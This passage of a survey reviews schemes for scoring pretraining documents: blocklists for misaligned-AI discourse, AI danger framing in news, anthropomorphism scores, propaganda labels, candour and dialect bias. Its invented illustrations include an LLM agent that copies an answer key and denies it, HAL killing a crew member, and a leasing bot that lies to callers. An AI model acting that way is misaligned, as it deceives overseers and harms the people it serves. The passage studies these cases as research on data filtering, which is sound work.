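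To check the list, the team labelled 529 documents. Most were web pages containing science-fiction terms, posts from LessWrong (a forum where AI risk is often discussed), or items from a collection of AI safety literature. Some had nothing to do with AI, some discussed it neutrally, and a few showed AI behaving well. The other 230 covered misaligned AI, which acts against its developers' intentions, or other non-human minds in conflict with people. The team wanted a list that would catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the text for midtraining, the last stage before the model's final tuning. The team replaced the flagged documents by repeating others from the corpus.

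Catching all 230 documents would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team designed the list around them and they came largely from places where the listed terms are common. A short story about a ship's computer that quietly starves its crew might contain none of those terms. The only limit on false alarms was the 10% ceiling.

Tice and colleagues print excerpts from three documents that the filter flagged. One is a news report on a public hearing about the ethics of military AI, illustrated with a robot that finds land mines. Another is an essay that praises AI for diagnosing cancer, then lists six kinds of AI that developers should avoid. The third is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course, before a guest says that humans would be in endless "genocidal conflict" with any other human-like species. None of the excerpts shows an AI system harming anyone,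 but GPT-5.1 also filtered out all three documents in a separate check.

A single term is enough for the blocklist to flag a manual for training neural networks, a safety paper about large language models, or a plot summary that names HAL 9000. In the terms of the opening section, the filter detects presence but can't assess depiction or endorsement. This suited the experiment, which needed a corpus with almost no AI discourse, but Tice and colleagues say that such rules are probably unsuitable for production.

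The blocklist would also remove good examples. For another part of the experiment, the team generated millions of documents in which an AI system takes the right action, with an explanation of why it avoided the wrong one. These documents usually have to mention the deception or power grab that the AI rejected, so they would very likely match the blocklist.

One improvement is to check that a page is about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) searched 12 newspapers and news sites for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles, some about Air India. It then used GPT-4o to name each article's three central topics and kept the articles where AI was one of them. This method reached an F1 of 0.85 on 100 hand-labelled articles and left 8,924 articles, less than a fifth of the total.

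### Danger in the news

Once a page is known to be about AI, a scorer can ask what role AI plays in it. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Software labeled the type of situation each sentence describes and who plays which part in it. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images is a "warning" with the artists as speakers. The researchers chose 19 situation types connected with danger, such as theft, weapons and risk, and drew 200 sentences from each six-month period.

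Two annotators, one with a background in computer science and the other in social science, then judged AI's role in the danger. The table shows how many sentences each annotator put in each category.

| AI's role | What it includes | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Extinction, job losses, fraud, unspecified risks | 70 and 62 | 128 and 135 |
| Neutral or unclear | Balanced accounts, some military news, fiction | 74 and 80 | 37 and 36 |
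| Protection from danger | AI that reduces a risk, "ethical" AI | 56 and 58 | 35 and 29 |

The annotators agreed on 78.5% of the sentences from before ChatGPT and 81.5% of those from after it, but Cohen's kappa fell from 0.675 to 0.637 because chance agreement rose from about 34% to 49%. Chance agreement rose because about two thirds of the later sentences showed AI as a source of danger. Both kappas are respectable for this kind of judgement, and higher than most of the figures for moral foundations in tweets. However, the annotators saw only sentences that the software had already selected for danger.

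The annotators had more trouble with fiction. One of them put 16 of the earlier sentences in a subcategory for danger in fiction or in a chatbot's output, and the other put none there. The scheme counts these sentences as neutral, which makes sense for a study of how journalists present real risks but less so for training data, because a novel about a murderous robot still depicts a dangerous AI.

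The scheme also doesn't record the journalist's own view. The share of "warning" situations tripled after ChatGPT's release, but a reporter who quotes a warning may disagree with it.

### The moral of an article

Piper and Pearman score whole articles and try to capture the lesson a reader would take away. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash state the moral of each article in one sentence, then sum it up in one to three keywords, avoiding "technology" and "AI". They randomly assigned each article one of eight prompt versions and gave both models the same version.

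The researchers then sorted the most common morals into two groups. Thirteen keywords, including "risk", "responsibility", "privacy" and "trust", mark a narrative of caution, and ten others, including "progress", "efficiency" and "opportunity", mark a narrative of innovation. An article can fit both narratives or neither. A weakness of the caution list is that an article about a hospital whose AI has earned its patients' trust could count as cautionary.

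Pairs of people rated how relevant the keywords were to 100 articles. At least 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's were rated moderately relevant or better. But an article can have many relevant morals, so two scorers could both do well on this test without choosing the same one. The two models' rankings of the most frequent keywords scored only 0.32 for the top ten and 0.40 for the top hundred on a measure of overlap where 1 means identical rankings. Piper and Pearman don't report how often two people would draw the same moral.

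The choice of model had a large effect on the result. For the first version of the prompt, the study's regression estimates that Gemini would give a cautionary keyword to about 65% of North American articles and 46% of articles in Chinese newspapers. GPT-4o would give one to about 48% of the North American articles. Changing the model therefore makes almost as much difference as changing the country, which is the difference the study was designed to measure. The regression adjusts for this by including the model as a variable, but a developer who discards every page above a threshold has no such adjustment.

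### Language that makes AI seem human

Many depictions of AI are neither dangerous nor reassuring but still suggest a mind, as when an article reports what an AI "thinks" a film star will look like at seventy. Ryazanov and colleagues found that this exact cliché made up more than a fifth of their human-like descriptions from before ChatGPT. They sorted such sentences into four levels:

- no human-like language, or unclear;
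- established technical terms, such as "machine learning";
- human terms for a task, such as "the AI wrote";
- thoughts, feelings or human social roles.

Agreement was lower than for danger, with a kappa of 0.545 for the earlier sentences and 0.425 for the later ones. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the annotators' different training. The computer scientist tended to see ordinary technical vocabulary where the social scientist saw a machine described as having a mind. In the later sample, the computer scientist assigned 39 sentences to the category of established terms, while the social scientist assigned 11. People who work with AI may therefore be poor judges of how human a description of it sounds to everyone else, and a rubric would have to state which readers' impressions it is meant to measure.

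Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, avoid the question by measuring the language around a term. Their method relies on the fact that English uses "he" and "she" for people and "it" for objects. The software hides the mention of the AI system in a sentence and has a small language model predict the missing word. The score compares the probabilities of the two kinds of pronoun:

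A = ln(probability of human pronouns / probability of non-human pronouns)

If the hidden words are "the system" in "the system decided to reject her application", and the model gives human pronouns a probability of 0.60 and non-human ones 0.05, the score is ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. A score of 0 means the sentence suits a person and an object equally well. The software scores a whole text by averaging the scores of the sentences that mention the system.

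Cheng and colleagues applied this method to more than a million mentions of terms such as "model" and "algorithm" in research abstracts and news headlines. Scores in the abstracts rose over 15 years, and headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on. The average score in a random sample was −3.28, which means the typical sentence suited an object about 27 times as well as a person.

To validate the scores, two of the researchers judged whether each of 400 sentences contained human-like language, without seeing its score. After two rounds of annotation they reached a kappa of 0.87. This is far above the figures of Ryazanov and colleagues, though a yes-or-no question is easier than a choice between four levels. The sentences they judged to have human-like language were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. This shows that the score is related to people's judgement,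 but not how often it would mislabel a page.

Some of the printed examples show the score's limits. A sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think" gets a high score, and one about AI models that can mimic human cognition gets a low one. The score reflects how a sentence treats the system grammatically and can miss what the sentence claims. A helpful AI and a treacherous one can also score the same, because the verbs typical of high-scoring sentences include both "assist" and "deceive". But the method takes little compute. Processing all those mentions took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. The score could be a reasonable first sign that AI is an actor in a text, though only in English.

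A prompt can include rules that a pronoun test can't. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that tells GPT-5.4 to look for two features. The first is a verb or description that people associate with human abilities, such as "understands" or "wants". The second is wording that presents AI as an independent agent, so "AI creates content" counts and "AI is used to create content" doesn't. The model returns each phrase it finds, which features the phrase has, and a short explanation. It has to skip denials, such as a statement that AI does not understand language, and count quotations but label them as quotations.

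On 100 short texts that were also checked by hand, 94% of the phrases the scorer found were correct, and it found 92% of the phrases found by hand. These are the best figures for any scheme in this section, but the task was easy. Each text was a few sentences in which a survey participant described a picture of a chatbot conversation. Some of the prompt's distinctions also look hard to apply elsewhere. In its examples, "the system identifies the problem" is human-like but "the classifier labels inputs" is not.

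Hou and colleagues used the prompt for an experiment that casts some doubt on how much such wording matters. They gave 718 Americans articles that described AI in either human-like or mechanical terms, and the wording made little or no difference to how the articles changed readers' opinions. Another 97 people read articles warning of disasters caused by AI. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and they became less confident in safety testing. For human readers, at least over a single sitting, what a text reports about AI matters more than whether it says the AI "thinks" or "processes". If training affects models similarly, developers should put more effort into scoring what AI does in a document than into scoring the verbs used to describe it.

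### How often machines speak for themselves

In some documents, the AI is the speaker. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases typical of chatbots in two pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma, and in the much smaller sets of sample conversations and ranked answers that developers use for final tuning. The Pile dates from before chatbot transcripts were common on the web, and Dolma is more recent. The figures are occurrences per billion tokens.

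| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Sample conversations | Ranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |

"As an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, or only about 730 times in 2.6 trillion tokens. The last row shows how easy it is to read too much into such counts. "I don't have feelings" was already in the Pile, where "as an AI language model" never occurs, so most of those saying it were presumably people.

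Šekrst also counted phrases that report a machine's speech, such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded". They occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma. Because Dolma is nearly seven times as large, the difference in rate is smaller, at 0.36 per billion tokens in the Pile and 0.54 in Dolma. The two fine-tuning datasets contain one such phrase in total.

Counts of exact phrases are a minimum, because they miss fictional robots that never use a stock phrase. They also can't distinguish a real transcript from a parody. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that pretraining text mostly describes AI in the third person, and that text in which an AI speaks as "I" appears mainly in a model's final tuning. A document rubric should record who is speaking, because a transcript in which a chatbot lies and an article about a lying chatbot could have the same danger score and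 the same moral.

### Four documents and four questions

Together, these schemes suggest four questions to ask about a web page: whether an AI acts, how it behaves, what the author thinks of that behaviour, and whether the AI is fictional. None of the schemes was designed to judge web pages as training data. The documents below are invented, and their scores are only illustrative.

The first is from a technical manual:

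> Train the neural network for ten epochs. If it stops improving, halve the learning rate.

The second is from a safety paper:

> In 12 of 100 test runs, the LLM agent copied the answer key and then denied it. Logging every file access stopped the cheating. Developers should run this test before release.

The third is a plot summary:

> HAL 9000 reports a fault that does not exist. When the astronauts plan to disconnect HAL, it kills one of them and refuses to let the other back into the ship.

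The last is a tip from a landlords' newsletter:

> Our leasing bot tells every caller that another family is about to sign, which is never true. We filled the building in a week, and I recommend the bot to everyone.

| | Manual | Safety paper | Plot summary | Landlord's tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI act? | No, a person trains it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How does it behave? | Not applicable | Badly: it cheats and lies | Badly: it kills | Badly: it lies to callers |
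| What does the author think of the behaviour? | Not applicable | Disapproves | Gives no opinion | Approves |
| Is the AI fictional? | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Blocklist of Tice and colleagues** | **Flag** | **Flag** | **Flag** | **Probably keep** |

The blocklist gets almost the whole set wrong. It flags the harmless manual because it contains "neural network", and it probably keeps the only text that recommends dishonest AI, because the landlord describes the lie in cheerful, ordinary words. The news schemes may not do much better. The software of Ryazanov and colleagues might never select the landlord's tip, because it contains no obvious danger word. A scorer looking for the tip's moral could easily return "efficiency", which would count as innovation.

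The question about the author has to concern their view of the behaviour, not of AI in general. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines interviews with AI professionals with an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It describes separate debates over whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and over whether to slow or speed up its development. Someone who wants faster development can still condemn a model that cheats. A single scale from "anti-AI" to "pro-AI" would put the landlord at the "pro-AI" end and the safety researcher at the "anti-AI" end.

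The question about fiction also needs careful wording, because a plot summary is a factual text about an imaginary machine. A scorer asked whether the document is fiction would answer "no" for the summary and "yes" for the film's script, although both depict the same murder.

### Does a warning count as a negative depiction?

The safety paper is the hardest of the four to classify because its author wants AI systems to be honest, but most of the text describes a dishonest one. People disagree about whether a developer should treat such a text as harmful.

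Those who would count safety writing as negative point out that a model learns from what a text describes as well as from what its author wants. If thousands of documents report that AI agents cheat when someone tests them, a model may learn that AI agents cheat, even if the writers disapprove. Safety writing also contains an unusual number of detailed accounts of deception and escapes from human control, which is why Tice and colleagues include it in AI discourse alongside science fiction. Hou and colleagues' experiment offers an analogy with human readers, since the warnings left them with a more negative view of AI, whatever the writers intended.

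The opposing view is that a warning about AI misconduct, like the massacre history, describes wrongdoing in order to condemn it. Removing the warning would remove the condemnation too, and would still leave the landlord's tip in place. Much of the text that explains what an AI system should not do, and why, is written as a warning. Tice and colleagues found that adding text about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did. They also found that a model trained on extra text about misaligned AI made fewer such choices after its final tuning than one trained on ordinary web text. The second result at least shows that more depictions of bad behaviour don't always produce a worse model.

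A filter against cautionary articles would also penalise North American newspapers partly for their negative tone on other subjects. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI are negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions they studied. But 41% of North American articles on other subjects are negative. When the researchers adjusted for how negative the articles were, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5.

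The experiment by Tice and colleagues can't settle the dispute, because their blocklist removed warnings, manuals and film plots together. Any benefit from filtering could have come from one of these kinds of text or from all of them, so a rubric should not assume either answer. If it scores the AI's behaviour and the author's view separately, a developer can remove only the texts that approve of bad behaviour, or remove every text that depicts it, and compare the resulting models.

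Some warnings may also deserve a different score from others. If the danger is that texts teach a model what to expect of AI, then a claim that every advanced AI will deceive its makers should do more damage than a report of one system's failure in one test. None of the schemes above records whether a text presents bad behaviour as typical. The invented safety paper does not present it that way, since its agent cheated in 12 of 100 runs and presumably did the work in the other 88.

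## How are propaganda, persuasion and honesty annotated?

A writer can mislead readers by pressuring them or by claiming more than the evidence supports. Researchers who study propaganda mark the words a writer uses to pressure readers, whether by frightening them, insulting an opponent or offering a false choice. Other researchers, who mostly study science reporting and the credibility of news, label how well a text's claims match its evidence. A developer who wants a model to write honestly would find the evidence labels more useful, because people use the same propaganda techniques for good causes and bad ones.

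### Marking techniques in the news

Early propaganda detectors learned from labels for whole news outlets, so every article from a propagandistic outlet counted as propaganda. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) objected that such outlets also publish neutral articles to seem credible, and that respectable outlets sometimes push an agenda. They had professional annotators mark every span of text that used one of 18 propaganda techniques in 451 articles. They did not use crowdworkers, partly because in early trials people seldom recognised propaganda they agreed with.

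The team drew its techniques from older lists of between 7 and 69 entries. It kept only those that occur in journalism and that a reader can recognise without consulting other sources. It therefore excluded card stacking, the selective presentation of facts, because readers can't tell from an article alone what its author left out.

In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) used the corpus for a competition at SemEval, a series of shared tests for language software. They enlarged the corpus to 536 articles with 8,981 marked spans and cut the list to 14 techniques, mostly by merging rare ones. Competitors could try to find the spans, to name the technique in a given span, or both. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) report in *ProBel* that the 2023 competition used 23 techniques, covered nine languages and labelled whole paragraphs.

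The list has since grown to 25 techniques in six groups. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) applies this list to parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish and to Russian social media.

| Group | What the writer does | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person or group instead of the argument | Name calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation |
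| Justification | Supports a statement with an appeal | Flag-waving; appeals to authority, popularity, fear and values |
| Distraction | Draws attention away from the topic | Straw man, whataboutism, red herring, appeal to pity |
| Simplification | Leaves out causes, consequences or choices | Causal and consequential oversimplification, false dilemma, false equivalence |
| Call | Urges readers to act or think in some way | Slogans, conversation killers, appeal to time |
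| Manipulative wording | Uses words that stir or confuse | Loaded language, vagueness, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

Annotators can spot some of these techniques in a single word, but others require them to follow an argument. An annotator has to remember what an opponent said to recognise a straw man, which distorts the opponent's position. Whataboutism answers a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy, and Piskorski and colleagues found it hard to spot in long debates, where a change of topic can seem relevant. Vagueness is difficult because the annotator has to notice that a sentence has no definite meaning.

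### Why spans are harder to agree on than labels

Cohen's kappa requires both annotators to label the same fixed set of items. When annotators mark spans of text, each decides how many spans there are and where they begin and end. Da San Martino and colleagues therefore used the gamma measure, which pairs up the two annotators' spans as well as possible and then lowers the score for differences in position and propaganda technique. A gamma of 1 means a perfect match.

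| Comparison | Spans only | Spans and techniques |
|---|---|---|
| First pair of annotators, working separately | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Second pair, working separately | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Each annotator against the final labels | 0.42 to 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.74 |

Requiring annotators to name the technique lowered agreement by only 0.06. They had more trouble noticing the spans, because they had to search articles of about 900 words with 18 definitions in mind. After working separately, each pair met with a third person to settle the final labels. They kept 5,921 of the 11,122 spans that only one annotator had marked, so about four fifths of the 7,485 final labels came from spans that one of the two annotators had missed.

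Boundaries cause further disagreement. Suppose one annotator marks "childish shouting" as loaded language and another marks "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting". They have noticed the same insult, but the 17 characters they share are all of the shorter span and only 49% of the longer one. An F1 score that gives credit for partial overlap would be:

2 × 1 × 0.49 / (1 + 0.49) ≈ 0.65

*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) reports an average of 0.63 on a similar measure for Indian news articles, based on a sample of only 46 spans in 20 articles. The average could reflect many small differences of this kind or a smaller number of missed spans.

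Published agreement figures are often higher than agreement between annotators working independently. The 2020 competition's gamma of 0.6, for example, measures how well annotators agreed with final labels they had helped to settle. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that gamma is undefined if either annotator marks nothing, so researchers have to leave those texts out. Many pages in a web corpus should have no marks, and gamma can't measure whether annotators agree about them.

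### How well language models find techniques

Kasner and colleagues tested six language models on the 2019 corpus. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached a gamma of 0.16 against the final labels, about half the 0.31 that the human annotators reached with each other in a trial before the main annotation.

Kmainasi and colleagues tested newer models on an easier question, whether a short piece of news or social media text contains any technique. The table shows macro-F1 over the two answers.

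| System | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.470 | 0.499 |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt only | 0.673 | 0.505 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.735 | 0.763 |

The small fine-tuned model beat both large ones, probably because it had learned these particular annotators' thresholds. But its score fell to 0.24 in English and 0.41 in Arabic when it had to mark the spans and name the techniques. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both now have successors, which may do better.

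In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) asked models which of the 14 techniques appear anywhere in an article, without using spans, which is closer to what a document rubric needs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an F1 of 0.64. Creanga and colleagues describe this as beating the 2020 competition, but the teams in that competition had a different task, classifying spans they had been given. Gemini was very good at detecting loaded language (0.94) and poor at detecting the bandwagon appeal that everyone else is doing something (0.18).

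The models tended to label more techniques than the annotators did. Recall divided by precision gives the number of techniques a model labels for each one the annotators labeled. This ratio is 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 2.6 (0.947/0.367) for GPT-4.1 when the prompt also asked for an explanation of each technique. A model that has to explain its answers can apparently justify labeling almost any technique, so the earlier advice to put reasons before scores may not help here.

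Some of these extra findings may be correct instances that the annotators overlooked, as *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) suggests. This is plausible given how many spans one annotator of each pair missed. Kasner and colleagues checked 216 model annotations by hand, half on propaganda and half on errors in machine-written summaries of data, and judged about half of them fully correct. The correct ones had only a 24% overlap with human annotations of the same category. A low score against the human labels is therefore weak evidence that a model is wrong, but getting only about half of the annotations fully correct is still a poor result.

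### From spans to a score for the page

The simplest way to turn spans into a label is to count a text as propaganda if it contains at least one. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) uses this rule for sentences, and Kmainasi and colleagues use it for their yes-or-no labels. The rule works poorly for whole pages. In Kmainasi and colleagues' English data, 28% of the texts contain a technique. If sentences had techniques at that rate, independently of one another, a ten-sentence page would have about a 4% chance (0.72 to the tenth power) of containing none. Techniques cluster, so the real chance would be higher, but about half of all sentences in the Bulgarian and Polish debates contain one, so the rule would label nearly every speech as propaganda.

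Counting techniques per hundred words avoids this problem but mostly measures emotive vocabulary. Of the 7,485 labels in the 2019 corpus, 51% are for loaded language or name calling and 15 labels are for straw men, so a calm article built on a misrepresentation would score better than an angry but accurate one.

A count also doesn't show who is speaking. One of the printed examples of a slogan is "BUILD THE WALL!", in a sentence reporting that Donald Trump tweeted it. The article gets the label even though the reporter is only quoting Trump.

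The most serious problem is that the techniques do not show whether a text is right. Take an invented public health notice:

> Cholera is back in our city, and it is a killer. It took 200 of our people last year. Boil your water or risk your children's lives. The chief medical officer says the taps are unsafe. Protect our city.

And an invented pamphlet, with the same stand-in for an ethnic slur as before:

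> The hill-rats are back in our city, and they are killers. We buried 200 of our people last year. Drive them out or risk your children's lives. The bishop says they are dangerous. Protect our city.

An annotator who followed the definitions could mark five techniques in each:

| Technique | Notice | Pamphlet |
|---|---|---|
| Name calling | "a killer" | "hill-rats" |
| Appeal to fear | "risk your children's lives" | "risk your children's lives" |
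| False dilemma | Boil the water or endanger children | Expel a people or endanger children |
| Appeal to authority | The chief medical officer | The bishop |
| Flag-waving | "Protect our city" | "Protect our city" |

Each label fits the notice on a reasonable reading of its definition. The definition of name calling covers anything the audience fears, and the 2020 paper's own example is a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus "Public Enemy Number 1". Citing a valid expert counts as an appeal to authority if the text gives no other evidence. The notice offers a false dilemma because people could also buy bottled water. The paper's example of repetition comes from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech.

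Any score that depends only on the number and type of techniques must be the same for the notice and the pamphlet. They differ in whether the fear is justified and in what a reader who followed the text would do, but the taxonomy records neither. This is because it includes only techniques that annotators can judge without outside sources, and an annotator can't tell from the text alone whether there is cholera in the water. Kmainasi and colleagues warn that people could use detectors of these techniques to suppress legitimate criticism, satire or political expression. A strict filter on a training corpus would also remove much campaigning, public health writing and ordinary political writing.

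The labels can still be useful for describing a corpus. Developers could count them to see how much of the text relies on fear or insults, as long as they don't call the result a measure of dishonesty.

### Certainty and exaggeration

Epistemic honesty, or candour, is a separate property. In a candid text, the claims match the evidence offered, and the author states any uncertainty, names sources and discloses their own interests. The cholera notice could keep all its persuasion techniques and still be more candid if it added that a laboratory found the bacteria in 14 of 20 tap-water samples, and that nobody yet knows how they got in.

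The most careful work on stated uncertainty concerns scientific findings. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, had annotators rate how certain a finding sounds on a six-point scale. In a separate round, to keep one judgement from influencing the other, annotators marked whether the wording was certain or uncertain about six aspects:

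- **Number:** a specific quantity, as in "approximately 250 people".
- **Extent:** the size of a change or share, as in "a moderate increase".
- **Probability:** whether something happens or is linked to something else.
- **Condition:** what the result depends on.
- **Framing:** how firmly the writer presents it, as in "we suspect" or "we conclude".
- **Suggestion:** what people should do next.

After an hour's training and four rounds of practice, the annotators reached an alpha of 0.67 for overall certainty and an average of 0.57 for the aspects. These figures compare well with most of those for moral values, but the annotators were experienced readers of science, and the researchers had kept only the ones whose labels agreed well with a reference set.

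Counting hedges such as "may" and "possibly" is a poor substitute for this kind of judgement. The number of hedges had a correlation of 0.55 with the certainty ratings, and so explains about 30% of their variation. For example, a sentence that calls for further research into whether a relationship is causal plainly expresses uncertainty but contains no hedge from the standard list. A small fine-tuned language model reached a correlation of 0.63, or 0.57 on randomly chosen findings.

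A certainty score doesn't show whether the certainty is deserved. Research on exaggeration addresses this by comparing two texts, usually a scientific paper and the press release or news story about it. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) gives the scale for the strength of a causal claim:

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship stated |
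| 1 | X is associated with Y |
| 2 | X might cause Y under some circumstance |
| 3 | X causes Y |

A press release exaggerates if its claim is at level 3 and the paper's is at level 1. According to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), researchers who compared press releases with the papers by hand found exaggerated claims in a third of the releases and exaggerated advice in 40%.

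Pei and Jurgens found that, across 6,586 findings, news reports described results with less certainty than the papers' abstracts did. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but both can be true because press releases and news reports are different texts, and because certainty and causal strength are different properties. "Coffee might cause insomnia in some people" sounds less certain than "coffee is associated with insomnia", but it makes a stronger causal claim. A rubric that rewarded hedging would therefore reward some exaggerated claims because they contain the word "might".

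Automatic detection of exaggeration was still weak in 2021, when *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* called the task very challenging and predicted worse results on press releases that simplify the science more. Its models are old, but web pages that simplify a study for general readers pose the same difficulty.

### Comparing a claim with the evidence beside it

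Most web pages don't have a matching scientific paper, so a document rubric has to compare a page's claims with the evidence on the page. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) does this for research on the inner workings of neural networks. Seven language models rated 186 claims on a scale of strength, once for the claim's wording and once for the method behind it. The gap is the wording's rating minus the method's, and a positive gap indicates overclaiming.

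The researchers decided in advance to aim for an alpha above 0.6. The models reached 0.66 for methods but only 0.56 for the wording of claims. The gap between the two ratings is less reliable than readers may infer from these figures, because a one-step error in either rating changes it by one. Both figures measure only how well language models agree with one another.

*RIGOURATE* (2026) covers more than 10,000 claims from scientific papers. Language models select the sentences, tables and figures from the same paper that support each claim. The software numbers the sentences so that the models can refer to them without copying, which prevents invented quotations. The models' selections usually contain the same central evidence but differ in how much of the surrounding text they include. Propaganda annotation has the same boundary problem, but the problem matters less here because a few extra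 sentences rarely change whether the evidence supports the claim.

For ordinary news, researchers use credibility signals, small pieces of evidence about whether to believe a text. *A Structured Response to Misinformation* (Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2018) divides them into content signals, which a reader can judge from the text, and context signals, which require outside sources or information about the article. *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (2023) uses a language model to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to a question about each signal, such as whether an article fails to support its claims with evidence. The "unsure" option is sensible because a scorer that must choose will guess. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 papers and found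 no agreed list of signals or standard scale for combining them.

### Candour is easier to see than truth

A scorer that sees only the page has most of what it needs to judge candour and little of what it needs to judge truth:

| Question | Visible on the page | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Do the claims match the evidence offered? | Whether the wording goes beyond the printed figures | Whether the figures are real |
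| Does the author state uncertainty? | Which claims are qualified | How much doubt experts have |
| Does the author name sources? | Names, links and quotations | Whether the sources support the claim |
| Does the author disclose interests? | A disclosure, if there is one | An undisclosed payment |

These questions separate the two invented texts slightly. The notice attributes the 200 deaths to cholera. The pamphlet places 200 burials next to an accusation and leaves readers to make the connection, so it offers no evidence for its central claim. However, neither text gives a source for its number, and both rest on one person's word. A high candour score also doesn't make a text harmless, since a well-funded hate group could publish a pamphlet with footnotes, stated doubts and a full list of donors.

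Srba and colleagues describe research on Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who invented parts of his stories. The research found that his false articles contained less dense information and sounded less confident than his genuine ones. This partly challenges the claim that truth can't be judged from the text alone, though the evidence comes from only one reporter. A candour rubric that gave points for sounding uncertain could have scored Blair's inventions above his honest reporting. The points should go to uncertainty about something specific, with a reason, rather than to a tentative tone.

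A language model also uses its own knowledge when it scores a page. Srba and colleagues list models alongside encyclopedias and research studies as references for checking facts. A model may well recognise a wrong date for a famous event, but it is much less likely to have information about whether last week's water tests in one city found cholera. Readers can't tell from the score whether the model relied on knowledge or guessed.

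Scorers can judge more when they have outside information. Comparing a press release with the original paper reveals exaggeration that a scorer couldn't detect from the release alone, which supports the distinction between candour and truth. But the comparison shows only whether the release is faithful to the paper, and the paper itself may be wrong.

Rating sources takes less work than rating pages, since one rating covers thousands of pages, but an article may not deserve its outlet's reputation. Da San Martino and colleagues started labelling spans of text because of this problem. They still used outlet ratings to choose their articles, which seems a better use for them, because ratings can help a developer decide where to look, but judging a particular page requires reading it. The signal "cites low-credibility sources" combines the two approaches, because a scorer can find the citation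 on the page but needs outside knowledge to rate the source.

Checking claims against retrieved documents comes closest to measuring truth, but the software must identify each claim, find a reliable document about it and decide whether the two agree. An error at any step can produce a wrong verdict. For a corpus of billions of pages, it would be more practical to score every page for candour and check facts only on a sample, or in subjects such as medicine where false claims do the most damage.

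The schemes in this section come from news, political debate, social media and scientific writing. Among the labels that developers have already applied to billions of web documents, the commercial-bias property of Idahl and colleagues is the closest to candour, but it doesn't measure candour itself. An advertisement is commercially biased even if it names the seller and makes only accurate claims. A product review in neutral language could have little visible bias even though the manufacturer paid for it, and a candid author would disclose that payment.

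## Whose culture, politics and dialect do the rubrics favour?

A page can be kind, careful and candid and still get a low score because of its author's dialect, politics or country. Suppose someone writes this in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak:

> My brother be working nights, so I watch his kids. They good company.

Someone else writes the same thing in White Mainstream English, the variety found on Wikipedia and in most American newspapers:

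> My brother usually works nights, so I watch his kids. They're good company.

Both invented posts describe the same kindness, so a score for moral content should be the same for both.

### Where bias enters, and how to test for it

The scores could differ because of the rubric's wording, the person or model applying it, or the distilled classifier, so each source of bias needs a separate test.

| Source of bias | How the first post could lose points | Test |
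|---|---|---|
| Wording | An anchor rewards "correct grammar" | Change the anchor, keep the scorer and documents the same, and see which scores move |
| Person or model | The scorer takes the dialect as a sign of carelessness | Keep the rubric and documents the same, change the scorer, and compare scores for each dialect |
| Distilled classifier | Its training data contained almost no posts like this one | Compare the classifier with the original scorer on each dialect separately |

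Pairs of texts with the same content make all three tests more informative. Without them, a lower average for one group may reflect a real difference in what its members wrote about.

The classifier's bias is the easiest to miss. A later audit estimated that AAL made up 0.03% of FineWeb. If the FineWeb team's 50,000 test pages had the same share, about 15 of them were in AAL, and the classifier could have scored all 15 wrongly without visibly changing its overall F1.

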